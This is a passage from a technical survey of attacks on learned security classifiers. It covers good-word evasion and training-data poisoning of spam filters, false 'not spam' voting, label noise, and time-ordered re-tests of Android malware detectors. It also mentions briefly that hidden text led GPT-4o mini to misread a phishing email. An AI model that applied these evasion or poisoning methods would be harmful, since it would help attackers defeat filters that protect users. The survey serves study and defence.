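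In the experiments, the filter gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message it misses, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it flags as spam. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses points for every change. In the simplest version, the spammer loses 1 point per added word, so it can add up to 20 words to a message without a net loss.

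The spammer's best reply to an ordinary naive Bayes filter is the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through:

$$\min \sum_i W_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \Delta_i \ge \text{gap}$$

Here $W_i$ is the cost of change $i$, $\Delta_i$ is how much it lowers the log-odds, and the gap is how far the message scores above the threshold. If all words cost the same, the spammer adds the strongest good words first. If the minimum cost of closing the gap exceeds 20 points, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

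The filter replies by working backwards. When a message $x'$ arrives, the filter considers every original message $x$ that the spammer would have turned into $x'$, and adds up how likely each of those is as spam:

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

$A(x)$ is the spammer's best version of $x$. A message with many innocent words can still look suspicious if those are exactly the words the spammer would have added to a typical advertisement.

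Dalvi and colleagues tested this in three versions of the game on Ling-Spam, the linguistics mailing list with 481 spam messages. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when the penalty for flagging a ham message was 10 points.

| What the spammer could do | Naive Bayes, no attack | Naive Bayes, under attack | New filter, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add words at a fixed price | 94 | 481 | 93 |
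| Add words priced by length | 94 | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 94 | 408 | 164 |

Adding words defeated naive Bayes completely, but the new filter undid almost all of the damage. It also flagged no ham messages in the two versions with added words, whereas naive Bayes had flagged two.

These results depend on each side knowing a lot about the other. The spammer knows every weight in the naive Bayes filter but does not expect the filter to adjust. The filter's designer knows the spammer's prices and budget, and assumes that the spammer always finds the cheapest disguise. Dalvi and colleagues concede that such knowledge is unlikely in practice, but expect that each side can make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the attacker's perfect knowledge unrealistic, and study instead how an attacker can learn enough about a filter by sending it test messages.

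The mathematics suggests that rough guesses may not be enough. Dalvi and colleagues prove that in an optimal disguise, undoing any single change would get the message flagged again. A spammer who adds a few more words than necessary breaks this pattern. In the example with a score of +6, adding sixteen words scoring −0.5 each would bring the message to −2, and removing any one of them would still leave it at −1.5. The new filter would therefore not treat the message as optimally disguised spam, and would deliver it. The spammer would lose only a few points by adding the extra words.

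The formula also lets through some undisguised spam. It assumes that a spammer would disguise any advertisement that could be disguised for less than 20 points, so the filter classifies a blatant one left undisguised as ham. Dalvi and colleagues noticed that this effect also helps, because the filter stops flagging some legitimate messages that look like spam. But the old SpamAssassin releases had shown that many real spammers hardly adapt, and this filter would give them an advantage. The published Ling-Spam results include no test of the new filter on unaltered spam.

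When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, the filter's score kept alternating between two values instead of converging. Words that the spammer added in one round became evidence of spam, so the spammer dropped them. Each new model learned only from the latest round, so it treated the abandoned words as innocent again, and the spammer went back to them.

Unlike recorded mail, a simulated attack includes a response to the filter under test, but only the response that the tester thought of. A tester who tried only random words, as in Graham-Cumming's first test, would have concluded that the Hotmail filters were safe, yet a word list compiled from news articles and public spam could get half of the blocked spam past one of them. A failed simulated attack is therefore weak evidence that a filter is secure, while a successful one proves that the filter has a weakness but not that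 spammers will use it.

### Whether added words keep working

Sceptics replied that a filter that keeps learning comes to treat the spammer's tricks as evidence of spam. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam a year after his first essay. In his mail, "Viagra" indicated spam with a probability of 0.9848 (odds of about 65 to 1) and "V1agra" with a probability of 0.9998 (about 5,000 to 1), so the disguise made the message much easier to catch. He thought adding chunks of books or news stories to spam had little effect either way, since they resembled neither spam nor his legitimate mail.

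The Hotmail data support Graham's argument about random words. He had expected them to be roughly neutral, but by 2004 they counted against a message, probably because so many spammers had used them. His argument is weaker for words that legitimate senders use all the time. Retraining can make such a word neutral, but if the filter starts to treat it as a sign of spam, ordinary messages that contain it will get higher spam scores too.

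*Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter* (Blosser and Josephsen, 2004) provides the best early evidence from a working system. Blosser and Josephsen ran one shared filter for more than 2,000 accounts at VHA, an American alliance of hospitals. When VHA used simpler filters, the two administrators saw spammers monitor which messages arrived and change the rest. After the switch to Bogofilter in April 2003, attacks with added or disguised words were common, but they estimate that the filter continued to block 98% to 99% of spam for more than a year. They kept it up to date by training it on 15 to 20 new messages a day, which took one person about four hours a week.

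Their estimate comes from users' reports, mail logs and manual inspection rather than a labelled sample, so the true share of missed spam could be higher. They know of only two business messages that the filter blocked through its own error, but recipients could not see what it had refused. One was a staff survey. The filter delivered the English version but blocked copies that also contained Spanish, because Spanish words had appeared mostly in spam during its training.

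Spammers were still adding innocent text two decades later, though by then they usually hid it from the reader. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined 386 phishing emails reported to a French organisation in 2024. Of these, 15.3% contained hidden passages of meaningful text, such as news articles or parts of Wikipedia, and 15.1% contained long hidden strings of random characters. Barracuda counted a million emails in a 2026 campaign that placed hidden stories and project notes beneath warnings about expiring reward points (Underhill, 2026, *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*). The method's persistence suggests that attackers think it works, but these counts don't show how many messages would have been blocked without the extra text.

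Hiding the text also gives the filter something new to detect. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* reports that hidden content was much more common in spam than in ham in August 2025, although legitimate marketing mail also hides tracking images and alternative layouts. The sample was messages that customers had reclassified, so it may not represent ordinary mail. Talos recommends removing all invisible content before a classifier reads the message. Language models need this protection too. In one example, a little hidden text led GPT-4o mini to read a phishing email as an attempt to schedule a meeting rather than a request for action.

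Other defences deal with innocent text that remains visible. Graham suggested checking whether the suspicious words in a message all occur close together. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), Jorgensen and colleagues proposed a related defence that uses multiple instance learning, an existing technique, to judge parts of a message separately. This prevents a harmless part from cancelling out a spammy one.

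Graham believed that spammers were likely to beat filters only by rewriting their spam in less suspicious language, and he remarked that "It would take AI to do that." Such rewriting leaves no padding for a filter to remove or learn to distrust. In *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), language models reworded phishing emails, and Gmail's accuracy fell from 96.8% on the original emails to 94.3% and 88.0% on two reworded sets, while SpamAssassin's fell from 95.8% to 93.3% and 86.5%. The published counts fit a test with 600 phishing emails, of which Gmail missed 11 in the original wording and 41 and 117 in the two reworded sets.

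### Disguised words and RETVec

A spammer can also disguise the words that count against a message, using misspellings, lookalike letters from other alphabets or invisible characters. A filter that looks words up in a fixed vocabulary may not recognise the altered versions. Graham relied on the filter to learn each new spelling, but a filter can learn a spelling only after someone has used it.

*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a component that Google built to recognise disguised words it has not seen before. It replaces the part of a classifier that turns text into numbers. RETVec encodes up to 16 characters of each word directly, rather than looking the word up in a vocabulary that might lack it. A small neural network then converts this encoding into 256 numbers. The researchers trained the network on words from 157 languages and on altered copies of those words,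 so that a word and its misspellings receive similar numbers.

In one test, three automated attacks changed characters in 1,000 news articles that a classifier had to sort by topic. The attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time against the classifier with RETVec and 71.3% against the same model with SentencePiece, a widely used alternative. RETVec without its trained network did almost as well, at 45.6%, so most of the improvement came from encoding the characters directly. These results are only a rough guide to how RETVec would perform in a spam filter, because the classifier sorted news.

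Google (2023) announced that RETVec had improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% and reduced false positives by 19.4%. In the paper, however, 38% is the share of the previous model's missed spam that RETVec catches. The detection rate itself rises by about 0.51 percentage points at a false positive rate of 0.80%, which implies that the share of spam missed fell from about 1.3% to 0.8%. The paper's test used Google's stored evaluation mail, so it does not show how spammers responded once RETVec was in use.

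RETVec does little against good-word attacks, since the added words are spelled correctly. The character changes it does address may also be less common than text placed in images. Of the 386 French phishing emails, only one used lookalike letters and 16 split words with formatting codes, while 181 put their text in an image, which a component that reads characters cannot process. Lookalike letters may be rare in that sample because filters already catch them, and users can only report emails they receive.

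### Harmless content in malicious programs

Malware writers can try the same thing with a learned malware detector. If the detector treats some features as signs of a benign program, they can add those features to a malicious one, for example as text that is never displayed or code that never runs.

But the program must still run, and a small change in the wrong place can stop it from working. A person can understand a misspelled advertisement, whereas a computer executes instructions exactly as written. In terms of Dalvi and colleagues' game, adding inactive content is easy for the attacker, while removing or altering the parts that do the harm is hard.

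*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack that relied on inactive content. Newsome and colleagues attacked Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise computer worms from samples, by adding meaningless features to a worm. Once Polygraph relied on those features, the attackers left them out, and the worm escaped detection but still worked because it did not need them. Unlike a good-word attack, this one misled the detector during training.

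If attackers can only add content, a developer can defend against them by choosing a classifier whose score never falls when content is added. A spam filter that set all its negative weights to zero would keep the message from the first example at +6, however many good words it contained. But such a classifier ignores all evidence that an item is harmless, so it will tend to flag more benign programs. It also doesn't protect against attackers who conceal the harmful parts, as packers do.

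Attacks on malware detectors are also harder to simulate properly because the altered program must still work. A tester who changes only the list of features given to the classifier may find a combination that no working program could have, and so exaggerate the danger. To count an evasion as real, the tester has to build the altered program, run it and confirm it still does what the original did. Tests on spam have a milder version of this problem. Lowd and Meek counted a message as a success once it got past the filter, even with 100 unrelated words attached, and did not test whether anyone would still respond to it.

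## Poisoned training mail and unreliable user reports

Lowd and Meek found that only retraining was effective against good-word attacks. But a filter that is retrained learns from the mail that arrives and the labels users give that mail. An attacker can send messages that make the filter learn wrongly, which researchers call poisoning. Honest users can cause the same problem by mislabelling their mail.

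### Turning ordinary words into signs of spam

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes through its training mail in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). Their attacker wants the filter to block so many legitimate messages that the user switches it off and sees all the spam again. The attacker does not need to falsify any labels, because the planted messages are spam and enter training as spam. The ordinary words in those messages cause the harm.

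SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of ham) and 1 (typical of spam). Leaving out a correction for words with few examples, the score of a word $w$ is

$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{\text{share of spam containing }w}{\text{share of spam containing }w+\text{share of ham containing }w}$$

Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages. An attacker then adds 101 spam messages, 1% of the new total, each containing all three words in this invented example.

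| Word | Ham containing it | Spam containing it, before | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 2,000 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Occasional | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Rare | 10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

The common word's score hardly changes, while the rare word goes from a sign of ham to a strong sign of spam. Huang and colleagues point out that rare words are the easiest to poison, but any one of them is unlikely to appear in the next legitimate message. Graham had trusted the special vocabulary of a person's work as evidence of ham. An attacker who can guess that vocabulary needs very few messages to make the recipient's filter treat it as evidence of spam.

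An attacker who knows nothing about the recipient can include a whole dictionary in each attack message. Nelson and colleagues tested this dictionary attack on 10,000 training messages from the 2005 TREC public corpus, half of them spam. After 101 attack messages, each containing the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of the ham. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. A simulated ideal attack, which included every possible word, soon made the filter label all ham as spam.

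Measuring the attack as 1% of messages understates its size, because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the other mail together. An administrator who checked message sizes would probably notice them. Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adjust their messages to get past such checks, but did not test this.

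The second attack by Nelson and colleagues targets a particular message. A contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a competitor's bid could send the customer spam that mentions the competitor's company, products and employees. They simulated this with an inbox of 5,000 messages and 20 target messages. They sent 300 attack messages, about 6% of the inbox size (the paper's figure of 16% is a mistake). When the attacker had guessed 30% of the words in the target, the filter reclassified 60% of the targets from ham to spam or "unsure". With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, it misclassified the target 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets. The attack is hard for the victim to detect, since other mail keeps arriving.

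In these experiments, the filter learned from every attack message. In practice, the number it learns from depends on how the training mail is chosen. The administrators at the hospital alliance VHA chose theirs by hand, and would have been very unlikely to pick a message containing a dictionary. A filter that trains automatically on all incoming mail lacks this protection. Training only on the filter's mistakes should help somewhat, because the filter stops learning from further copies of the attack messages once it recognises them as spam. But if it retrains once a week, all the copies it missed that week enter the training set together.

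### Two defences and their costs

Nelson and colleagues' first defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it. RONI draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message, then compares how many test messages each gets wrong. It does this five times with new draws and rejects the message if adding it causes many more errors on average.

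In a preliminary test, each dictionary message made the small filter lose an average of at least 6.8 additional ham messages. None of 120 ordinary spam messages made it lose more than 4.4 additional ham messages on average. A cutoff between these values caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. The tiny training sets make this possible, because one message in 21 affects a filter far more than one in 10,000.

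RONI takes a lot of computation. Each candidate message requires ten small training runs and 500 test classifications, or 5 million classifications for a training set of 10,000 messages. The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is also narrow, and a larger sample of ordinary spam might close it. Among non-attack messages, RONI is most likely to wrongly reject spam worded like ordinary mail, which the filter particularly needs to learn about. RONI also failed completely against targeted attacks, because it measures harm to mail that has already arrived, and the targeted message has not yet arrived.

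One participant on the SpamBayes mailing list suggested adding RONI to the program. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that people who trained the filter manually already did something like it by intuition.

The second defence accepts the poisoned word scores and moves the thresholds. By default, SpamBayes calls a message ham if it scores 0.15 or less and spam if it scores above 0.9, and is unsure about the rest. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham, so most spam may still score higher than most ham. The defence trains the filter on half the mail and scores the other half. For each possible threshold $t$, it then calculates

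$$g(t)=\frac{\text{spam scoring below }t}{\text{spam scoring below }t+\text{ham scoring above }t}$$

One version puts the lower threshold where $g$ is 0.05 and the upper one where $g$ is 0.95. Under attack, the filter never labelled ham as spam and was unsure about only a moderate share of the ham. But it was unsure about almost all the spam, even when attack messages made up just 1% of the training mail. The user would get the legitimate mail back but would have to sort nearly all the spam by hand.

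### False reports to webmail providers

The best-documented real attacks use false labels instead of planted words. Large webmail providers learn from users who mark messages as "spam" or "not spam". Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (*Spam or ham?*, 2011) examined four months of these votes at one provider. They found that spammers used bots to control large numbers of compromised accounts and vote "not spam" on the spam those accounts received. The votes let the spammers' computers send spam for longer before the provider blocked them.

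Ramachandran and colleagues built a detector to find groups of accounts involved in such voting. It flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 170,000 of every 100 million honest accounts, so how many of the 1.1 million were really involved depends on how many accounts it examined.

Gmail has faced the same tactic. In the blog post *Attacks against machine learning*, Elie Bursztein of Google (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google counted at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The post is good evidence that spammers try this, but it does not show how well the tactic works because it does not report how much extra spam reached users.

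Nelson and colleagues had excluded this kind of attack by assuming that attack messages always enter training as spam. However, they noted that attack messages labelled as ham could be more powerful, since these could get spam into the inbox.

Bursztein recommends that the provider limit how much any small group of users or network addresses contributes to the training data, compare each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and release the new one only if it correctly classifies a "golden" collection of known attacks and normal content. Each precaution leaves a gap. An attacker with a million compromised accounts can stay below a limit on each account. Comparing two versions can show that behavior changed, but not whether poisoning or ordinary drift caused the change. The golden collection has the same weakness as RONI, because it protects only mail that resembles what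 is already in it.

False reports can also get legitimate content blocked. Bursztein shows an underground advertisement about using Google against a competitor, and advises providers never to penalise anyone based on user reports alone.

On its research site Securelist, the security company Kaspersky calls poisoning far more dangerous than evasion for DeepQuarantine, one component of its spam filter. Outsiders cannot query that component directly, which makes evasion difficult, but the mail they send may still end up in its training data.

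### Honest mistakes and honest disagreement

Well-meaning users also give filters wrong labels. In *Going Mini*, Sculley and Cormack list human error rates of 4%, 5% and 16% for the TREC public corpora of 2005 and 2007 and a test collection from the 2008 CEAS challenge.

Some of these apparent errors are differences of opinion. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007) uses the term "gray mail" for messages that could reasonably count as either spam or ham. Its best detection method looked for mass mailings whose recipients had labelled the copies differently. A filter shared by all users receives contradictory training labels for such mail. According to *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008), even an optimal shared filter will do badly on gray mail unless it accounts for each user's preferences. With a simple model of each user added, the filter caught up to 40%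 more spam.

Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, tested how well the best filters, including recent TREC winners, cope with wrong training labels. In one test, they flipped labels at random, with the same probability for every message. In another, they took the labels from votes on SpamOrHam, a website where volunteers had judged messages from the 2005 TREC corpus. The site showed each message as it would look in Outlook, together with its raw text (Virus Bulletin, 2006). The volunteers were judging strangers' mail, so they could not know which newsletters the recipient had signed up for.

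Both kinds of error did serious damage, and some filters failed. Sculley and Cormack then modified the filters to make them less sensitive to individual labels. This worked well against random errors but much less well against the volunteers' errors, which left a modified support vector machine, for example, with mediocre results. They concluded that natural errors were the harder problem.

Kolcz and Cormack (2009) found that people's labelling errors depend strongly on the content of the message, which is a good reason to expect them to affect a filter differently from random errors. Random errors partly cancel out because the filter is also trained on many correct labels for similar messages. If most users mislabel the same kind of newsletter, most of the filter's training labels for that kind are wrong.

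### Scoring a filter with wrong labels

Wrong labels can also distort the test itself. In Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, this is the main objection to the 2008 result. If a filter has a true error rate $e$, the labels have an error rate $\ell$, and the two kinds of error are independent, the measured error rate is

$$m=e(1-\ell)+\ell(1-e)$$

When a test checks a spam filter against user reports, the filter appears wrong if either the filter or the user is wrong, but not both. If both are wrong about the same message, they agree, and the test counts the filter's verdict as correct.

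If 300 of 10,000 messages (3%) have wrong labels, a perfect filter has a measured error rate of 3.0%. A filter with a true error rate of 0.5% makes 50 mistakes. If these are independent of the label errors, one or two of them fall on mislabelled messages, and the measured rate is about 3.5%. The perfect filter still has the lower measured rate, but label errors account for all of its rate and most of the other filter's.

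When the errors are independent, a tester who knows $\ell$ can solve the formula for $e$, but the result is very sensitive to $\ell$. If the measured rate is 3.47%, a label error rate of 3.0% gives a true filter error rate of 0.5%, while a label error rate of 3.4% gives less than 0.1%.

If the errors are not independent, the ranking can reverse. Suppose all 50 of the second filter's mistakes are on newsletters that users have also mislabelled. It then disagrees with only 250 labels, so its measured error rate is 2.5%, lower than the perfect filter's. This could easily happen in practice, because filters learn from users' labels. When a filter repeats the users' mistakes, the test counts them as correct, and it penalizes a filter that classifies those messages correctly.

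To get better labels, Cormack and Kołcz used 80,476 messages from the 2005 TREC corpus on which at least two SpamOrHam volunteers had voted. They trained 17 filters on one volunteer's vote for each message and kept another volunteer's vote for checking. The two votes disagreed on about 10% of the messages, which implies that each volunteer made random errors on about 5%. Cormack and Kołcz then combined all the filters' scores into one verdict per message and used these verdicts as new labels.

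The table shows five of the filters. Each filter's error rate is measured at the threshold where its false positive and false negative rates are equal. Ranking errors are again the number of ham-spam pairs out of 10,000 that the filter ordered wrongly.

| Filter | Error rate, volunteer labels | Error rate, TREC labels | Error rate, combined labels | Ranking errors, TREC labels | Ranking errors, combined labels |
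| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine, modified | 6.76% | 1.82% | 0.85% | 30 | 4.1 |
| Logistic regression, slower learning | 6.90% | 2.13% | 1.26% | 14 | 5.2 |
| Bogofilter | 7.35% | 2.88% | 2.01% | 53 | 21 |
| Logistic regression | 8.30% | 4.27% | 3.61% | 125 | 90 |
| Support vector machine | 9.71% | 5.99% | 5.37% | 206 | 150 |

The unmodified support vector machine, Sculley and Wachman's TREC filter, was the worst of the 17 filters when trained on the volunteers' votes. Its training put a high penalty on every message it failed to fit, so it learned the wrong labels as well as the right ones. Lowering the penalty let it ignore labels that contradicted the rest and made it the best filter by error rate. Slowing down logistic regression's learning, so that no single message changed it much, also helped a great deal.

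The modified support vector machine was only average on ranking errors when Cormack and Kołcz scored it with the TREC labels, but it was the best when they used the combined labels. A plausible explanation is that AUC penalizes a filter for being confidently right about a mislabelled message. Suppose an obviously legitimate message is labelled spam. A filter that gives it the lowest score has every comparison with a ham message counted as wrong, while a less certain filter has only some counted as wrong. The error rate counts one mistake for either filter.

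With the combined labels, the filters trained on volunteers' votes did about as well as Sculley and Cormack's filters had done with random errors. Cormack and Kołcz therefore doubt Sculley and Cormack's conclusion that natural errors are more harmful than random ones, and they attribute the earlier result for the best filter largely to wrong labels in the scoring.

The new labels come from the filters under test, so if all the filters make the same mistake, it becomes part of the ground truth and the error rates come out too low. Cormack and Kołcz acknowledge this risk of "group think". They checked the new labels against the second set of volunteer votes, which agreed with the combined verdicts more often than with TREC's labels. But this check was not fully independent, because they had defined the truth as the majority opinion of such volunteers and the filters had trained on volunteers'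 votes. The volunteers considered 59.6% of the messages spam, compared with 57.5% in TREC's labels, so part of the disagreement was about what spam is. Having a person re-judge the disputed messages, as Mr X did, avoids the circularity but requires access to the mail.

The repairs were also less reliable on a second collection, 198,574 messages from the 2008 CEAS challenge that the recipients had labelled. The unmodified support vector machine, the worst filter on the TREC mail, had the third-fewest ranking errors of 11 filters on this collection. A common way to reduce the effect of wrong labels is to split the training mail among several copies of a filter and combine their results. Doing this with eight copies nearly doubled the support vector machine's ranking errors but halved those of logistic regression.

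A simpler way to limit the damage is to give the filter less evidence to work with, so that it can memorise fewer mistakes. In *Going Mini*, Sculley and Cormack built filters that used between 2 and 64 short character strings as evidence, while the usual filters considered about a million. The small filters came closest to matching the large ones' performance when the training labels contained human errors.

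### Learning fast enough, but not too fast

Drift is a reason to retrain often and discard old mail quickly, but doing so also lets an attacker poison the filter faster. Suppose a filter for someone who receives 200 messages a day, as Mr X did, learns only from the most recent 10,000 messages, or about 50 days of mail. An attacker needs about 100 messages to control 1% of its training data. If the filter learns only from the last 1,000 messages, ten are enough, but they drop out of the training data after five days instead of 50. To keep control of 1%, the attacker has to send about two messages a day in either case.

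Attackers can also avoid causing a sudden change by working gradually. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment with a detector that learned what normal network traffic looks like and retrained every week. The attacker added meaningless traffic, increasing the amount by a fixed percentage each week, so that the detector would later miss a flood of requests meant to overload a target. Weekly increases of 5% or 15% made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks, while increases of 1% or 2% took much longer but were harder to notice.

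At 5% a week, the added traffic doubles in about 14 weeks, yet each week looks much like the one before. Comparing each new classifier only with its predecessor, as Bursztein suggests, could therefore miss the attack. Comparing it with a version from several months earlier would show the accumulated change, but also several months of ordinary drift. Someone would have to examine the items the two versions classify differently to tell the causes apart. Malware detectors have similar weak points in the antivirus labels they learn from and in the drift alarms that signal when to retrain.

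A provider can also hold back new training mail for a few days while it looks for suspicious reports, but TREC's delayed-label tests showed that such delays make the best filters much less accurate.

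## Android malware detectors and the TESSERACT study

In the 2010s, researchers published learned detectors for Android malware with F1 scores as high as 0.99. F1 combines precision and the detection rate, and its maximum is 1. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) rebuilt three of these detectors and tested them on apps newer than their training data, with a realistic share of malware. The scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.64. Most of the difference came from mistakes that spam researchers had described more than ten years earlier.

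### Three detectors and their random splits

Drebin, published in 2014, works much like a spam filter that checks which words a message contains. Without running an app, it lists the permissions the app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. A linear support vector machine gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights. MaMaDroid, from 2017, measures how often an app's functions call one another and passes these frequencies to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The third detector, which later papers call DeepDrebin, applies a neural network to Drebin's features.

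Drebin's developers had split their apps at random ten times, each time training on two thirds and testing on the rest. MaMaDroid's best score came from ten-fold cross-validation on a collection that was 86% malware. The neural network's developers also used a random split. This was normal practice, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite ten malware studies that used cross-validation. They include their own earlier work among the research with unrealistic tests.

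For the new test, Pendlebury and colleagues took 129,728 apps dated 2014 to 2016 from AndroZoo, a public archive of apps from Google Play and other markets. They labeled the apps with VirusTotal, which runs a file through dozens of antivirus programs. An app counted as benign if no program flagged it and as malware if at least four did. They left out apps with one to three detections, which made up about 13% of the archive. This gives cleaner labels but probably makes the test easier than real use, where a detector has to judge the doubtful apps too.

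### Training on the future

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split puts members of almost every family in the training set, so most malicious apps in the test set have a relative there. In real use, new families keep appearing. Cormack and Lynam had described the same effect with their burst of five nearly identical spam messages.

In 2015, Allix and colleagues showed in *Are Your Training Datasets Yet Relevant?* that training Android malware detectors on apps newer than the test apps inflates their scores. Scores can still be inflated when the training apps are older than the test apps, if the malware and the benign apps come from different periods. New versions of Android add functions, so if the malware is older than the benign apps, a detector can do well by checking whether an app uses a recent function. MaMaDroid's data had this fault. Martins da Cruz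 and Cormack had found a similar fault in email, where a filter trained on old ham and new spam learned to recognise new messages.

The table shows the F1 scores Pendlebury and colleagues measured for two of the detectors. The share of malware is the same in training and testing.

| How they chose the apps | Drebin, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | Drebin, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
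| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Malware and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015–16 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With 10% malware, testing in order of time reduces Drebin's score by about a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. Mismatched periods raise both scores compared with the last row, but they can also lower a score. An extended version of the study, also titled *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), used five years of apps, and Drebin scored 0.30 with mismatched periods and 0.47 with matching ones. A detector that has learned to tell old apps from new ones will do well or badly depending on how the ages of the malicious and harmless apps compare in the test.

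### Testing with too much malware

In the two right-hand columns, the effect of time almost disappears. Drebin scores 0.94 on apps up to two years newer than its training data when 90% of those apps are malware. But a program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on the same test, because its precision would be 0.9 and its detection rate 1. With 10% malware, the same program would score only 0.18.

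Pendlebury and colleagues removed benign apps from the test set to produce the higher shares of malware. Removing them raises precision and F1 even though the detector is no better. Fawcett had similarly noted that a ranking of spam filters at one prevalence of spam may not hold at another.

The real share of malware is hard to know. The estimates available to Pendlebury and colleagues ranged from 6%, from an unnamed company, to 18.8% of all apps in AndroZoo, and they chose 10%. At the error rates they measured for Drebin, precision would be about 67% if 6% of apps were malware and 88% if 18.8% were. The share may be lower still on Google Play alone. *The Illusion of Success* (Tegegn and Rubin, 2026) reports that less than 1% of 2.5 million apps there were found to be malicious. If the share were 1%, only about a quarter of Drebin's alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

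### Three constraints and a score over time

Pendlebury and colleagues turned these points into three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, such as a month, the malware and the benign apps must come from the same time. The same should hold for the training data.
3. The share of malware in the test must be close to the share a detector would meet in use.

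The third rule doesn't apply to training, because developers can train on whatever mixture works best.

To summarise the results, they introduced AUT, the area under the curve of a detector's performance over time. If the monthly scores are $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_N$,

$$\text{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{s_1+s_2}{2}+\frac{s_2+s_3}{2}+\dots+\frac{s_{N-1}+s_N}{2}\right)$$

Suppose a detector's F1 over four successive months is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The averages for each pair of adjacent months are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the average of those is 0.6.

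A detector that scored 0.6 every month would also have an AUT of 0.6, and so would one that improved steadily from 0.3 to 0.9. AUT therefore measures how well a detector does over a period, not how fast it gets worse, so a reader needs the monthly scores to see the decline. Kan and colleagues later added an option to calculate AUT over shorter windows, partly for this reason.

### What the re-test found

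All three detectors trained on apps from 2014 and then ran for 24 months without an update. AUT for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for the neural network.

Most of the errors were missed malware. The test had about 72,000 apps, roughly 7,000 of them malicious. Drebin missed 3,851 of the malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 benign apps, a false positive rate of about 1.5%. The neural network missed 3,291 and flagged 968. MaMaDroid missed 5,689, about four fifths of the malware, but flagged only 274 benign apps.

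The ranking of the three detectors also changed with the test. MaMaDroid had the highest published score. Under cross-validation with 10% malware, Drebin and the neural network were about equal and MaMaDroid was behind. In the time-ordered test, the neural network came first overall, although Drebin was better in the first few months. Cormack and Bratko's comparison of test designs had likewise shown that the choice of test could change which spam filter looked best.

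A longer test by Kan and colleagues did not support the suggestion that the neural network might age better than Drebin. Pendlebury and colleagues had reasoned that linear support vector machines, such as Drebin, rely too heavily on a few features, which can go out of date. Kan and colleagues used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, again training on 2014 and testing on the following four years. Cross-validation gave F1 scores of 0.85 for Drebin and 0.84 for the neural network, while AUT over 48 months was 0.50 and 0.49. The neural network's AUT was higher over the first two years (0.64 against 0.61) and lower over the last two (0.36 against 0.39). The earlier study's two years of test data were too few to support a general claim about which method lasts longer.

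Other kinds of malware drifted less. A detector for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for malicious PDF files had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks. These numbers are not directly comparable with the Android results because malware made up about 37% of the Windows collection, which raises F1, and the PDF test's ten weeks may be too short for much drift to appear.

### What it costs to keep a detector current

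The easiest thing to change is the share of malware in the training data. Training MaMaDroid on 50% malware instead of 10% raised its AUT from 0.32 to 0.53. The detector found 3,000 more malicious apps, but its false positives rose from 274 to 4,160. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a false alarm does, which F1 doesn't measure.

The other methods require manual work. Full retraining adds every new app and its correct label to the training set each month. Active learning requires labels only for the apps whose classification is least certain. Rejection quarantines uncertain cases instead of classifying them. The table shows Kan and colleagues' results over 48 months, with original training data that was about 10% malware.

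| Method | Apps to label | Apps in quarantine, Drebin / neural network | AUT, Drebin | AUT, neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Active learning, 1% a month | 1,993 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Active learning, 10% a month | 20,127 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Active learning, 25% a month | 50,355 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Full retraining | 201,490 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
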